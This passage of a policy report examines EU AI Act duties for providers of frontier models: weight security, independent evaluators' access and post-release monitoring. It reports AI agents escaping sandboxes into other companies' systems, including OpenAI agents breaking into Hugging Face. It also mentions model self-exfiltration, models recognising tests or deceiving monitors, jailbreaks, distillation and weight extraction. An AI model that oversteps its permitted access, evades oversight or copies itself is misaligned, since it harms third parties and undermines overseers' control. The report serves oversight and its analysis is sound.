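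Recital 115 blurs this line by including "circumvention of safety measures" among cybersecurity concerns. Taken literally, that would also bring jailbreaks, prompts that bypass a model's restrictions, under Article 55(1)(d). Samwald and colleagues instead treat resistance to jailbreaks as a property of the safety mitigations. Their division is easier to work with, because a security team that guards servers can do little about the wording of prompts. A provider asked about cybersecurity would still be wise to say where in its reply it covers jailbreaks.

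A model that acts outside its permitted environment is harder to classify. If it copies its own weights to an outside server, the Code treats this as insider theft, which falls under Article 55(1)(d). But an AI agent can also break out of a sandbox and into another company's computers without moving the model's weights, because the agent's software can send requests back to the model. The provider has then lost control of the agent but still has the only copy of the model. That risk falls under Article 55(1)(b), and the Code lists loss of control among the systemic risks that every signatory must assess.

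In the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, as The Star described them, models reached other organisations' systems during testing. The newspaper mentions no stolen weights, but the incidents are still relevant to theft because the Code also relies on sandboxes to stop models from copying themselves. A provider whose sandbox failed to contain an agent should explain what other safeguards protected the weights from that agent.

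Theft also matters under Article 55(1)(b), because the Code lists vulnerability to theft and poor infrastructure security as possible sources of systemic risk. A provider may conclude that a model with dangerous biological knowledge is acceptable because its filters catch nearly all harmful requests. But someone who stole the model could run it without those filters, so the assessment has to include the chance of theft.

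### Public weights, rented data centres and distillation

Commitment 6 stops applying to a model once the provider publishes its weights, because there is nothing left to steal. A laboratory that plans to publish in October must still protect the weights in September, since it may decide against publishing or want to test its safeguards first.

A provider that publishes its model's weights must still comply with the rest of Article 55. The European Commission notes that providers may need to assess and mitigate systemic risks before release, because doing so afterwards is harder. A provider of open weights could answer the August question about theft in two sentences, but it would then have to explain, under the systemic risk duty in Article 55(1)(b), why it was acceptable to give everyone the weights.

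The Code also exempts a closed model if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little. But "inferior" is hard to apply when a model is worse than the best open model at coding but better at virology. The comparison is with a single model, so a provider should not be able to compare against one open model for coding and another for biology. The safest reading is that one open model must be better at everything that matters for systemic risk. Article 55(1)(d) of the Act has no such exemption, although the "adequate" protection it requires may be fairly modest for a model that adds nothing to what is freely available.

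Many laboratories run their models in data centres owned by cloud companies. The Act requires the provider to protect the physical infrastructure "of the model", whoever owns it. The provider can require access controls by contract, obtain audit reports, keep the encryption keys and use hardware that prevents the cloud company's staff from reading the weights. The Code's register must also include these locations. If a technician at a cloud company copied the weights, the provider would have to show that it had chosen and supervised the company properly. A reply that only named a well-known cloud company would be incomplete.

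Some cloud companies also sell access to other developers' models from their own servers. This can place more copies of the weights at other sites, and a complete answer should cover each of them.

Distillation is another way to copy a model. Someone sends the model a very large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers. The second model imitates the first, sometimes well, though its weights are different. The Code defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of weights or associated assets from secure storage. Distillation doesn't require entering that storage, so ordinary distillation by a paying customer is probably outside Commitment 6, even if it breaches the provider's terms of use.

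Two things complicate this. A distiller who uses hijacked accounts has arguably gained unauthorised access, which Commitment 6 does mention. Attackers can also sometimes recover real weights through the public interface. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted the complete final layer of two small OpenAI models this way for less than $20. That is much closer to theft, although a single layer is far from a working model.

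Distillation can spread a dangerous ability without the original safeguards, and a provider would have to consider that risk under Article 55(1)(b) even where Article 55(1)(d) does not apply. Limits on how much an account can extract and checks on who holds the account hinder both distillation and misuse. A provider risks little by describing these measures in its answer about theft, as long as it doesn't present them as protection for the stored weights.

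### What providers have published about their security

The usual yardstick is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report published by RAND, a US research institute. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Irregular counts 38 distinct attack methods in the report, which also estimates how feasible each is for different kinds of attackers. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, summarises the scale: level 1 stops amateurs, level 3 stops cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and level 5 protects a target that a state's cyber forces have made a priority. Level 2 deals with professional but opportunistic attackers, and level 4 with the standard operations of leading states.

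The Code does not prescribe a security level. It asks signatories to explain how far their measures align with international standards or other guidance, such as the RAND report. The Code names two groups of attackers, capable non-state outsiders and insiders. They are close to the attackers in RAND's level 3, so level 3 is a reasonable estimate of the Code's minimum.

Some published commitments were lower than that, or hard to compare:

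- Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended level 2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It reserved levels 3 and 4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research.
- Anthropic applied its "ASL-3" security standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The standard aimed to stop most non-state attackers, but excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable states.
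- OpenAI's framework of April 2025 listed kinds of security controls for its more dangerous models and did not tie them to a RAND level.

All three documents predate the letters, and the Office would have been asking about protection in August 2026. They also set targets, and a company's actual security may be better or worse. Still, they raise the question of whether Anthropic and Google, which have both signed the Code, meet its standard on insiders. The Code's definition of insiders includes senior members of a research team, so a goal that leaves out sophisticated insiders appears to fall short unless the provider covers them in some other way.

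Outsiders can check very little of this. In *Security*, one specialist says that the laboratories' actual security levels are not public, and that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. This is a single account and names no company, but if it was accurate, the Code's requirement for a register of every copy of the weights addresses a real weakness. The Code lets signatories remove details from the public versions of their reports where publication would weaken security. This is reasonable because a full description of the defences would help a thief, but it leaves the AI Office as one of the few outside bodies able to compare providers.

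### Whether "adequate" can be judged without an agreed standard

The Act provides for a European harmonised standard, and a provider that follows it will be presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Until that standard exists, providers can rely on the Code. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects of frontier developers, and a minimum standard of practice. If the Office agrees, it will compare non-signatories' security with Appendix 4 too.

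The Commission can recognise bad security without a standard. European data protection law also requires "appropriate" security without a fixed list of measures, and authorities have enforced it for years. In 2020 the British regulator fined British Airways £20 million under that law after a data breach, partly because the airline had not used available precautions such as multi-factor login. A model developer that kept unencrypted weights on laptops, or did not know how many copies existed, would find it just as hard to defend itself.

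A provider that has done all this but could still lose its weights to a determined state is much harder to judge. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which is only in its first revision, describes level 5 as protection that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level in the United States, which implies that companies had not reached it. Every leading provider might be in breach if "adequate" meant level 5, but if it meant level 3, a provider could comply while a foreign intelligence service had a fair chance of stealing its best model. The Act does not settle which level is required, and the Code makes much of the answer depend on the provider's own security goal.

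The lower threshold is also moving. Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with modest resources more dangerous. The Code defines outside attackers by the work of ten professionals and a budget of €1 million, but three people with good AI agents may now be able to do what ten could in 2025, and ten people with agents can do more. A provider that tested its defences against what such a group could do in 2025 could truthfully report passing and still be poorly protected.

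The Code defines best practice partly by what providers of the most advanced models accept among themselves, but until now each company has known its own security far better than anyone else's. With several detailed replies to the same question from the August requests, the Office could see which protections most laboratories already have and ask the others why they lack them.

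## Outside evaluators' access and what becomes of their recommendations

The security matters Virkkunen named to Euractiv include the access that developers give external evaluators and what happens to safety recommendations from outsiders. The Code of Practice has detailed rules on evaluators' access. The question about recommendations is harder to tie to a specific rule, because no article of the AI Act on providers' duties mentions outside advice.

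### Who counts as an independent external evaluator

An external evaluator is independent if it reaches its own conclusions about a model. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes independence as freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission also expects evaluators to know the field of risk they are testing, such as biology or computer security, and how to evaluate a model.

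A provider's own tests are not independent, however good they are. Paid red-teaming, in which a provider hires people to provoke harmful behaviour in its model, is harder to classify. If the provider chooses the targets, owns the results and decides whether anyone else sees them, the testers are in effect extra staff. The same testers could be independent on another job if their contract let them choose their methods and publish their conclusions.

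The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, sets similar limits. AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. No payment may depend on the findings, though an ordinary fixed fee would be acceptable. The evaluator must also keep full editorial control.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds gaps in the Forum's longer standard, AEF-1. Its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and the standard cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. The article is openly hostile to the Forum, whose members Bak-Coleman considers captured by the industry, but the worry about future invitations is serious and applies even to an evaluator that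 takes no money.

The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June for a workshop on evaluators' qualifications, explicitly left out the experts the Commission may appoint for its own evaluations under Article 92.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55(1)(a) requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. The article does not specify who should do the testing. Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, and Annex XI calls for a description of internal or external adversarial testing, so a provider that used only its own staff could still comply with Article 55(1)(a).

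The AI Office's October page on evaluators' qualifications instead ties their involvement to Article 55(1)(b). It calls their involvement a key element of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, presumably because a company's assessment of its own product is less reliable when a launch depends on the result. That is plausible, but Article 55(1)(b) doesn't mention outside evaluators either. If a provider has not signed the Code, the Office would probably have to show that its internal testing of a particular model was inadequate. The absence of an outside evaluator would be evidence of that, but not a breach in itself.

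Only the Code sets a firm requirement on outside evaluation. Its first draft, as quoted by the technology news site The Decoder, called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and named the AI Office as one possible tester. The final version relies on evaluators the provider appoints.

### When the Code requires an outside evaluator

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own evaluations. The Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises the two exceptions as models already shown to be comparably safe and providers that cannot secure an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

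The first exception depends on a comparison with an earlier model. Benchmark results and features such as architecture decide whether two models are similar enough, and a provider usually has that information only about its own models, according to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The exception therefore helps an established laboratory with a minor update much more than a newcomer. If a laboratory released ten small updates and compared each with the one before, the tenth might also qualify despite differing greatly from the last model an outsider had tested. Comparing every update with that last tested model would be safer.

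A provider that relies on the second exception must have started looking for evaluators early. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 business days, and the provider must promptly notify the evaluators it identifies. A company that finishes a model on 1 March and wants to release it on 15 March must therefore begin its search before March. If the search fails, the company must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, and must justify the missing evaluation in its report to the AI Office.

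A provider might publish a call for evaluators on terms that let it suppress any finding, then report that it found nobody after several qualified groups refused. That should not satisfy the exception, because evaluators were available and refused because of the terms.

### The access a signatory owes

Evaluators are entitled to "adequate" access. Depending on the risk and the method, this can include:

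- the model's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts
- its activations and gradients, numbers that show what happens inside the model as it runs and how its output responds to changes
- its logits, the raw scores from which it picks each word
- the version with the fewest safety mitigations, often called "helpful-only" because it does not refuse requests

Evaluators should also receive relevant information, such as the system prompt and earlier test results, along with computing power and enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. They are not automatically entitled to every kind of access or support. For example, a group looking for hidden goals in a model may need gradients, but a group testing whether it can break into computer networks may not.

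After release, Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest mitigations, and the chains of thought of both where they exist. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing these evaluators and may not train on the evaluators' test data without permission. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules of conduct. They can delay publication of findings by no more than 30 business days, unless circumstances are exceptional. The exemption for similarly safe models applies here too.

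A provider can give this access through an interface, on its own premises, on hardware it supplies, or by publishing the weights. Publication alone may not be enough, because evaluators would still need access to any helpful-only version the provider kept in-house.

A useful reply to the August question would therefore state, for each evaluator, which version it tested, for how long, what the provider refused to share, and who could decide on publication.

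### What each kind of access lets an evaluator conclude

| Access | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the released model behaves, and whether users can get past its safeguards | Whether a refusal conceals an ability |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do if its safeguards fail or someone removes them | How well the public version is protected |
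| Reasoning traces and internals | Why the model acted as it did, and whether it recognised a test | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
| Staff, records and internal systems | Whether the company's practice matches its account | Anything outside the agreed scope |

If an evaluator asks a public model for help with a dangerous virus 100 times and gets 100 refusals, the evaluator knows that the safeguards stopped those requests. The model might be unable to help, or it might help if the request were worded differently. Testing the model without its safeguards shows whether it is able to help.

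Even then, the evaluator sees only behaviour. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in real use, and its reasoning may reveal this. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that evaluators need to examine a model's internals to find latent risks that input-output tests can miss.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, observes that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although much of the risk depends on how developers use and govern the models internally. Finding out whether a developer reads its own monitoring alerts, for example, takes interviews and records, because no amount of access to the model would reveal it.

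Of the four kinds of access, an evaluator can have a later one without the earlier ones, as two cases from 2026 show.

### The AI Security Institute and the model without safeguards

The AI Security Institute, a UK government research body, tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Security specialists had reviewed the network's design, and nobody had deliberately planted a way in. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026), the models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results do not reflect performance in public use.

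GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its attempts without human help. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Twelve successes in 12 attempts suggest a true success rate of at least about 78% in that setting. But no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

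The test is therefore strong evidence that the model has a dangerous ability. It doesn't show how often a customer using the public version would succeed, or how well the model would do against an alert company. An evaluator with only public access might not have learned what the model could do, because the safeguards could have blocked the attempt.

For OpenAI, such a test could count towards Appendix 3.5 if it took place before release, or towards the later access under Measure 3.5. It would cover only one kind of risk, so OpenAI would need other evaluations or an exemption for the rest.

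### METR and the records of an incident

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, had almost the opposite kind of access. In the summer it examined how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of this access in unusual detail.

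Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, many with the help of AI, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data.

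The visits showed why it matters who selects the data. For the first two, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, it added 1,196 partly overlapping transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used a shared message board. The later visits led METR to expand and revise its report significantly. If the work had ended after the planned two days, METR would have published a less detailed report, even though its formal independence would have been the same.

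METR took no fee, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. This should worry a regulator less than the sum suggests, because METR needed the models to analyse the transcripts and the free access did not depend on its findings. Its heavy reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, is a more practical problem, because METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

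METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one added at OpenAI's request. The questions covered what the agents did and why, but not the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the analysis to events between 7 and 13 July. METR instead says the agreed period began on 26 June, but that nearly all the transcripts it reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

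OpenAI could also redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited METR to publishing 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private report. METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions. It also admits that knowing a report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, but it acknowledges the pressure that Bak-Coleman describes, even though it has a good reputation and had no fee at stake. OpenAI's redaction rights also meant that METR lacked the full editorial control that the AI Evaluator Forum asks for.

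METR has since asked for more, recommending that independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and be able to run the models and analyse training data (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). The Commission's second question is about what a company does with such advice.

### What legal basis the second question has

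The best basis for asking what a provider did with an evaluator's recommendations is Article 55(1)(b), which requires the provider to mitigate systemic risks however it learns of them. If an evaluator reports that a filter against biological weapons fails in 12 of 50 attempts, the provider knows of a weakness, though it may choose a different fix from the one the evaluator proposed. If it releases the model unchanged and has no record of why, it will struggle to show that it took the risk seriously.

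The Code, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires a signatory's safety framework to describe "whether and, if so, by what process" input from external actors, including governments, influences decisions to develop, release or use a model. This requirement excludes the results of independent external evaluations, which Commitment 7 covers.

Under Commitment 7, a signatory must explain in its model report how it decided to proceed, including whether and how external evaluators' input informed the decision. It must also include any available reports from those evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. If a later finding seriously undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, it must update the model report.

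Commitment 8 concerns the people who should act on such findings. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the four responsibilities a signatory must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The signatory must give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. If an evaluator's warning reached a company's public affairs department but nobody involved in the release, the company would struggle to argue that its allocation of responsibility worked, even though nobody had rejected the advice.

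No article obliges a provider to follow an outsider's advice. The words "whether and, if so" even allow a signatory to write that outside input other than evaluations has no influence on its decisions. This freedom is reasonable because evaluators can be wrong or disagree with one another, and the provider remains legally responsible for the model. If one expert tells a company to delay a release for three months and another says extra monitoring would be enough, the company has to choose between them.

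But the Commission asked only how laboratories take recommendations into account. Article 91 allows the question because evidence that a company rejected good advice without reasons would be relevant to its compliance with Article 55(1)(b), even though rejecting advice is lawful. A provider must answer truthfully, and "we considered it and disagreed" can be a good answer.

It is less clear which recommendations count. An evaluator's report to the company plainly counts, and METR's public call probably counts for a company whose own agents were involved. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to reassess their resilience after the Zero Energy results. That advice was for organisations that might be attacked, so OpenAI could reasonably leave it out of its reply. A company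 also cannot be expected to account for every blog post about its models.

The simplest adequate answer would be a log that gives the date and source of each serious recommendation, who decided on it, what action was taken and why. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes part of what such a log could contain: internal and external testing for jailbreaks, the repairs that followed, and repeat tests to check that the model resists jailbreaks found earlier. The Office would learn more from the rejected recommendations than from the accepted ones, because they show where the company and its critics disagree about acceptable risk.

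Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that access alone will not reveal providers' choices about what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Lena says nobody compels providers to disclose these as decisions. That slightly overstates the case for signatories, which must describe and justify their criteria for acceptable risk, but the criticism is fair where a company simply stopped testing at the launch date.

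### The AI Office's work on evaluators inside companies

When the letters went out, the Office was still deciding what makes an evaluator qualified. At a workshop on 15 July, it had presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal aimed at scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Its workshop report, published on 21 October, describes the Office's views as subject to change. A provider answering in August or September could not have known how its evaluators would score, so it would be unfair to judge its past choices strictly by criteria published later. The replies may instead have helped the Office see what companies were already doing.

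The Office has since turned to embedded evaluation, which the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November defines as giving qualified independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. METR's six days at OpenAI were a short, narrow version of this. In September, the heads of several leading AI companies committed to hosting such evaluators. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

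The Office will hold an online workshop in January 2027. Its list of questions closely matches the difficulties in METR's case. The Office asks whether evaluators should see internal-only models, training data and incident records, how they could widen the scope of their work after it begins, and who would settle disputes. It also asks on what grounds a provider might redact or delay a report, and whether evaluators need cooling-off periods before taking other jobs.

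GovAI has proposed continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. The first assessments would cover the monitoring of agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that apply to them, and the alignment of the models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on developers' decisions.

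Neither the Act nor the Code currently requires a provider to host embedded evaluators. The Code's duties cover only access to models and the information needed to test them. A provider that refused in August to let outsiders interview its staff could still have complied if its evaluators had what they needed to assess the model. That may change if the Office comes to regard embedded evaluation as the state of the art, because Article 55(1)(a) requires evaluation methods to reflect it.

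## Monitoring how a model is used after release

The remaining security matter that Virkkunen named to Euractiv is how laboratories monitor the use of a model once it is available to the public. Tests before release can only estimate what millions of people will do with it. Neither that interview nor her later remark in Dublin, which Bot Mutiny quotes, shows which monitoring methods the Office asked about or what period the answers had to cover.

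### What post-market monitoring is

The Code of Practice calls this post-market monitoring. Its safety and security chapter, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines the term as monitoring a model from when it is placed on the market until the provider stops making it available there. A provider therefore has to monitor a model that it sells to only 50 vetted companies, even though few people would call it publicly available.

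Signatories gather information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave, and what effects it has. They use this information to decide whether the systemic risks are still acceptable and whether their report to the AI Office needs an update. Catching customers who break the rules is only part of this work. If hobbyists connect a chatbot model to a free tool and find that it can run a phishing campaign for hours without help, the provider has learned something important about what the model can do, even if no criminal has tried it yet.

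Article 72 of the AI Act uses the same term for a different duty. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to write a monitoring plan and collect data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider of that software can check whether it still ranks people fairly because it has a defined purpose, whereas a general-purpose model has no single purpose to check against.

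Reporting serious incidents is a separate duty from monitoring. Monitoring is continuous and mostly finds nothing to report, while an incident report follows a particular harm. The European Commission (2025) confirms in draft guidelines that the Article 73 reporting duty concerns high-risk systems. The duty for models with systemic risk is in Article 55(1)(c). A laboratory that sold recruitment software running on its own model could owe reports under both.

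### The basis in Article 55(1)(b)

The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks in Article 55(1)(b) covers risks that may stem from a model's development, placing on the market or use. A provider can hardly assess the risks from use without looking at how its model is used, so this duty is the natural basis for the August question.

The link is still an inference, because the Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention post-market monitoring. Recital 114 does, as an example of how to manage systemic risk. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) cites that recital and the whole of Article 55(1) for the commitment that contains its monitoring measure, Measure 3.5. Even a provider that has not signed the code would struggle to defend having no monitoring.

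### The methods in Measure 3.5

Measure 3.5 lists eleven methods as examples, which signatories must take into account but can choose among. The right-hand column contains inferences about what each method is good for.

| Method | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Feedback from end users | Faults that ordinary users notice, such as false or disturbing answers |
| Reporting channels, which may be anonymous | Concerns of people who fear retaliation, such as a customer's employees |
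| Incident report forms | Harm that has already happened, with details for tracing it |
| Bug bounties | Ways around the safeguards |
| Community evaluations and public leaderboards | Abilities that the provider's own tests missed |
| Dialogue with affected groups | Gradual harm that no single conversation reveals |
| Watching code repositories, known malware, forums and social media | Shared jailbreaks, malware written with the model, copies with the refusals removed |
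| Support for outside research | Effects that take long study, for example on users' beliefs |
| Privacy-preserving logging and analysis of metadata | Linked accounts, unusual volumes, repeated attempts at a forbidden task |
| Records of breaches of the rules on use, and of resulting incidents | Repeat offenders and safeguards that keep failing |
| Monitoring what outsiders cannot see, such as hidden chains of thought | Signs that the model is deceiving users or evading oversight |

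The measure adds free access for outside evaluators. Providers that run their own chatbot or other product must also monitor the model inside it.

Most of these methods depend on people volunteering information, which criminals helped by the model will not do. Logs, records of breaches and searches of public sites come closest to what Virkkunen described. A company that answered with only a feedback button and a bug bounty would have named two of the Code's methods but told the Office very little about how its model is used.

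Such an answer also needs to distinguish filtering from monitoring. Blocking a dangerous request is a safety mitigation, and it becomes part of monitoring when the provider records what the filter blocked and looks for patterns, such as one customer rewording the same request 300 times.

Signatories should have had a text to start from, because their model reports must describe how customers have used the model. A change in use can require an update, and signatories normally update the reports for their most capable models every six months anyway. The Office would learn more from the share of traffic the provider scans, how long it keeps logs, and the usual time between an alert and a decision.

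### When a finding becomes a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to keep track of serious incidents, document them, and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also report to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

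- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Commitment 9 of the Code sets deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". They run from the day the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and the provider must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

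| Type of harm | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A death has a longer deadline than a hack, presumably because a hack can spread while officials wait for the report.

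The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code says the Act's definitions prevail over its own terms. The theft of patient records would normally qualify anyway, as an infringement of data protection rights. It is less clear whether a network intrusion qualifies if nothing was taken or damaged. A provider that has not signed the Code could argue that it had nothing to report, but a signatory would be unwise to do so because it has promised to treat serious breaches as reportable.

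A near miss is an event in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Signatories do not have to report a near miss by itself, but they may have to update their model report because of it. If an incident happens later, the report on it should include any related pattern of near misses.

### An example with dates

Suppose a provider's software flags an account whose user has asked for code to break into hospital record systems. An analyst reads the conversation the next day and closes the account. The provider knows of no victim, so it records the request as a breach of its rules and sends no incident report.

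On Friday 9 October a hospital group in the EU announces that someone has stolen its patient records. The provider sees the news but has no reason to connect the theft to the closed account. On Monday 12 October the hospital's investigators send the provider a script they found on a server, and the script matches code in the closed account's log. The provider now has a reasonable suspicion, and the five-day reporting period ends on Saturday 17 October. If the attack had also seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operations, the report would have been due on Wednesday 14 October.

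The provider files on Friday 16 October. Its initial report covers the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its role. It also describes the provider's response and any action the provider recommends to the authorities. The full analysis of causes can come later, but the provider must send an update at least every four weeks, so the first update is due by 13 November. If the provider resolves the incident on 30 November, by repairing the weakness in its safeguards and helping to limit the damage, the final report is due by 29 January 2027. The provider must keep the documentation for at least five years.

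The Code accepts an incomplete first report because an investigation may not be finished by the deadline. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that had used its model Claude, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company had detected the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days working out its extent. If it reasonably suspected a serious breach on the first day, a five-day deadline would have fallen about halfway through that work.

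The example also shows a weakness in the deadlines, which is that worse monitoring can lead to fewer reports. If the provider had deleted its logs after three days, it could not have matched the script, and the five days might never have started. Commitment 9 offers some protection by requiring signatories to check police and media reports, research and incident databases, and to make it easier for customers and others to report incidents. Asking providers about the monitoring itself, as the Office apparently did in August, is better protection.

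### Models the provider cannot observe

A provider that publishes its model's weights doesn't see the requests or answers when people run their own copies. It can still search public sites for altered copies, read research, pay for reports of flaws and talk to companies that host the model. It can also study customers who use the model through its own service, but they are a poor sample because someone planning a crime has good reason to download a copy instead.

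A provider of open weights can't monitor every user, so it has to rely more on what it learned before release. Under the Code's definition, monitoring ends when the model is no longer available on the market. A provider might claim to have reached that point by removing the files from its website, even though thousands of copies could still be in use. Article 55(1)(b) covers risks from use and mentions no such end date, so the provider should not assume that its responsibility ends when the model leaves the market.

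Banks, hospitals and law firms often want contracts that bar the provider from keeping any of their data. The provider can still scan each request as it arrives and keep only the result, such as "possible malware, high confidence". Anthropic's 2025 terms let it keep such results even for customers with a no-storage agreement. But a provider that stores no conversations can't reread them after an incident or notice a plan spread over many sessions. The attackers in the espionage campaign had divided their work into small tasks that each looked harmless.

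Measure 3.5 has no exception for these customers, though the monitoring need only be "appropriate". A provider could vet them more thoroughly and require them by contract to monitor their own staff and report misuse. It should also tell the Office how much of its traffic the arrangement covers, because an answer describing excellent logs would be misleading if, for example, 40% of requests were never logged.

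**Models inside another company's product.** A travel company may put a chatbot on its website and send every question to a laboratory's model. The laboratory sees the questions but may see only one customer account, even though a million people could be using the chatbot. Closing the account to stop one abuser would cut off everyone else, so the laboratory needs the travel company either to attach a separate code to each user's requests or to find the abuser itself.

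A provider may see even less when a cloud company sells access to its model. Amazon, for instance, says that the developers of models on its Bedrock service cannot read customers' prompts, and Amazon runs its own automated checks for abuse. The Code expressly requires signatories to monitor the model inside their own products, but does not expressly require them to monitor it inside other companies' products. But a provider that chooses to sell its model this way still has to assess the risks from the model's use, and can negotiate for warnings and statistics before signing the contract.

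Companies that build on a model can also report alleged infringements by its provider to the AI Office, through a channel the European Commission announced in August. If a customer warned the provider about misuse and received no answer, the customer could report this, and the Office could compare the report with the provider's reply to the information request.

### Privacy and the providers' replies

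A log that helps an investigator trace an attack also contains thousands of conversations in which people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. EU data protection law, which the AI Act leaves in force, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

Even an accurate scanner exposes many innocent people's conversations to reviewers. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, 50 of them dangerous, and the scanner catches all 50 but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 harmless conversations. Reviewers would get about 10,000 false alarms a day, or 200 for every real case.

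Providers usually reply that software does most of the monitoring, that few employees can read conversations, and that they delete logs quickly. In 2025 OpenAI kept business customers' requests for up to 30 days by default, and stored nothing for some approved customers. Anthropic has published a tool, Clio, that groups conversations by subject and shows analysts summaries of the groups instead of the conversations. This works well for common behaviour, such as a wave of election spam, but much less well for finding one person who wants to make a biological weapon, because Clio protects privacy partly by hiding very small groups. The provider still needs a scanner that can pick out that one conversation, and someone with permission to read it.

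Courts can also override a provider's promise to delete data. In 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the general duty to preserve new chats ended after several months. The Code reflects part of this tension between privacy and record-keeping. It refers to "privacy-preserving" logging and lets signatories redact incident reports where other EU law requires it. It sets no retention period for ordinary logs, so each provider has to choose and defend its own.

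### What providers' misuse reports leave out

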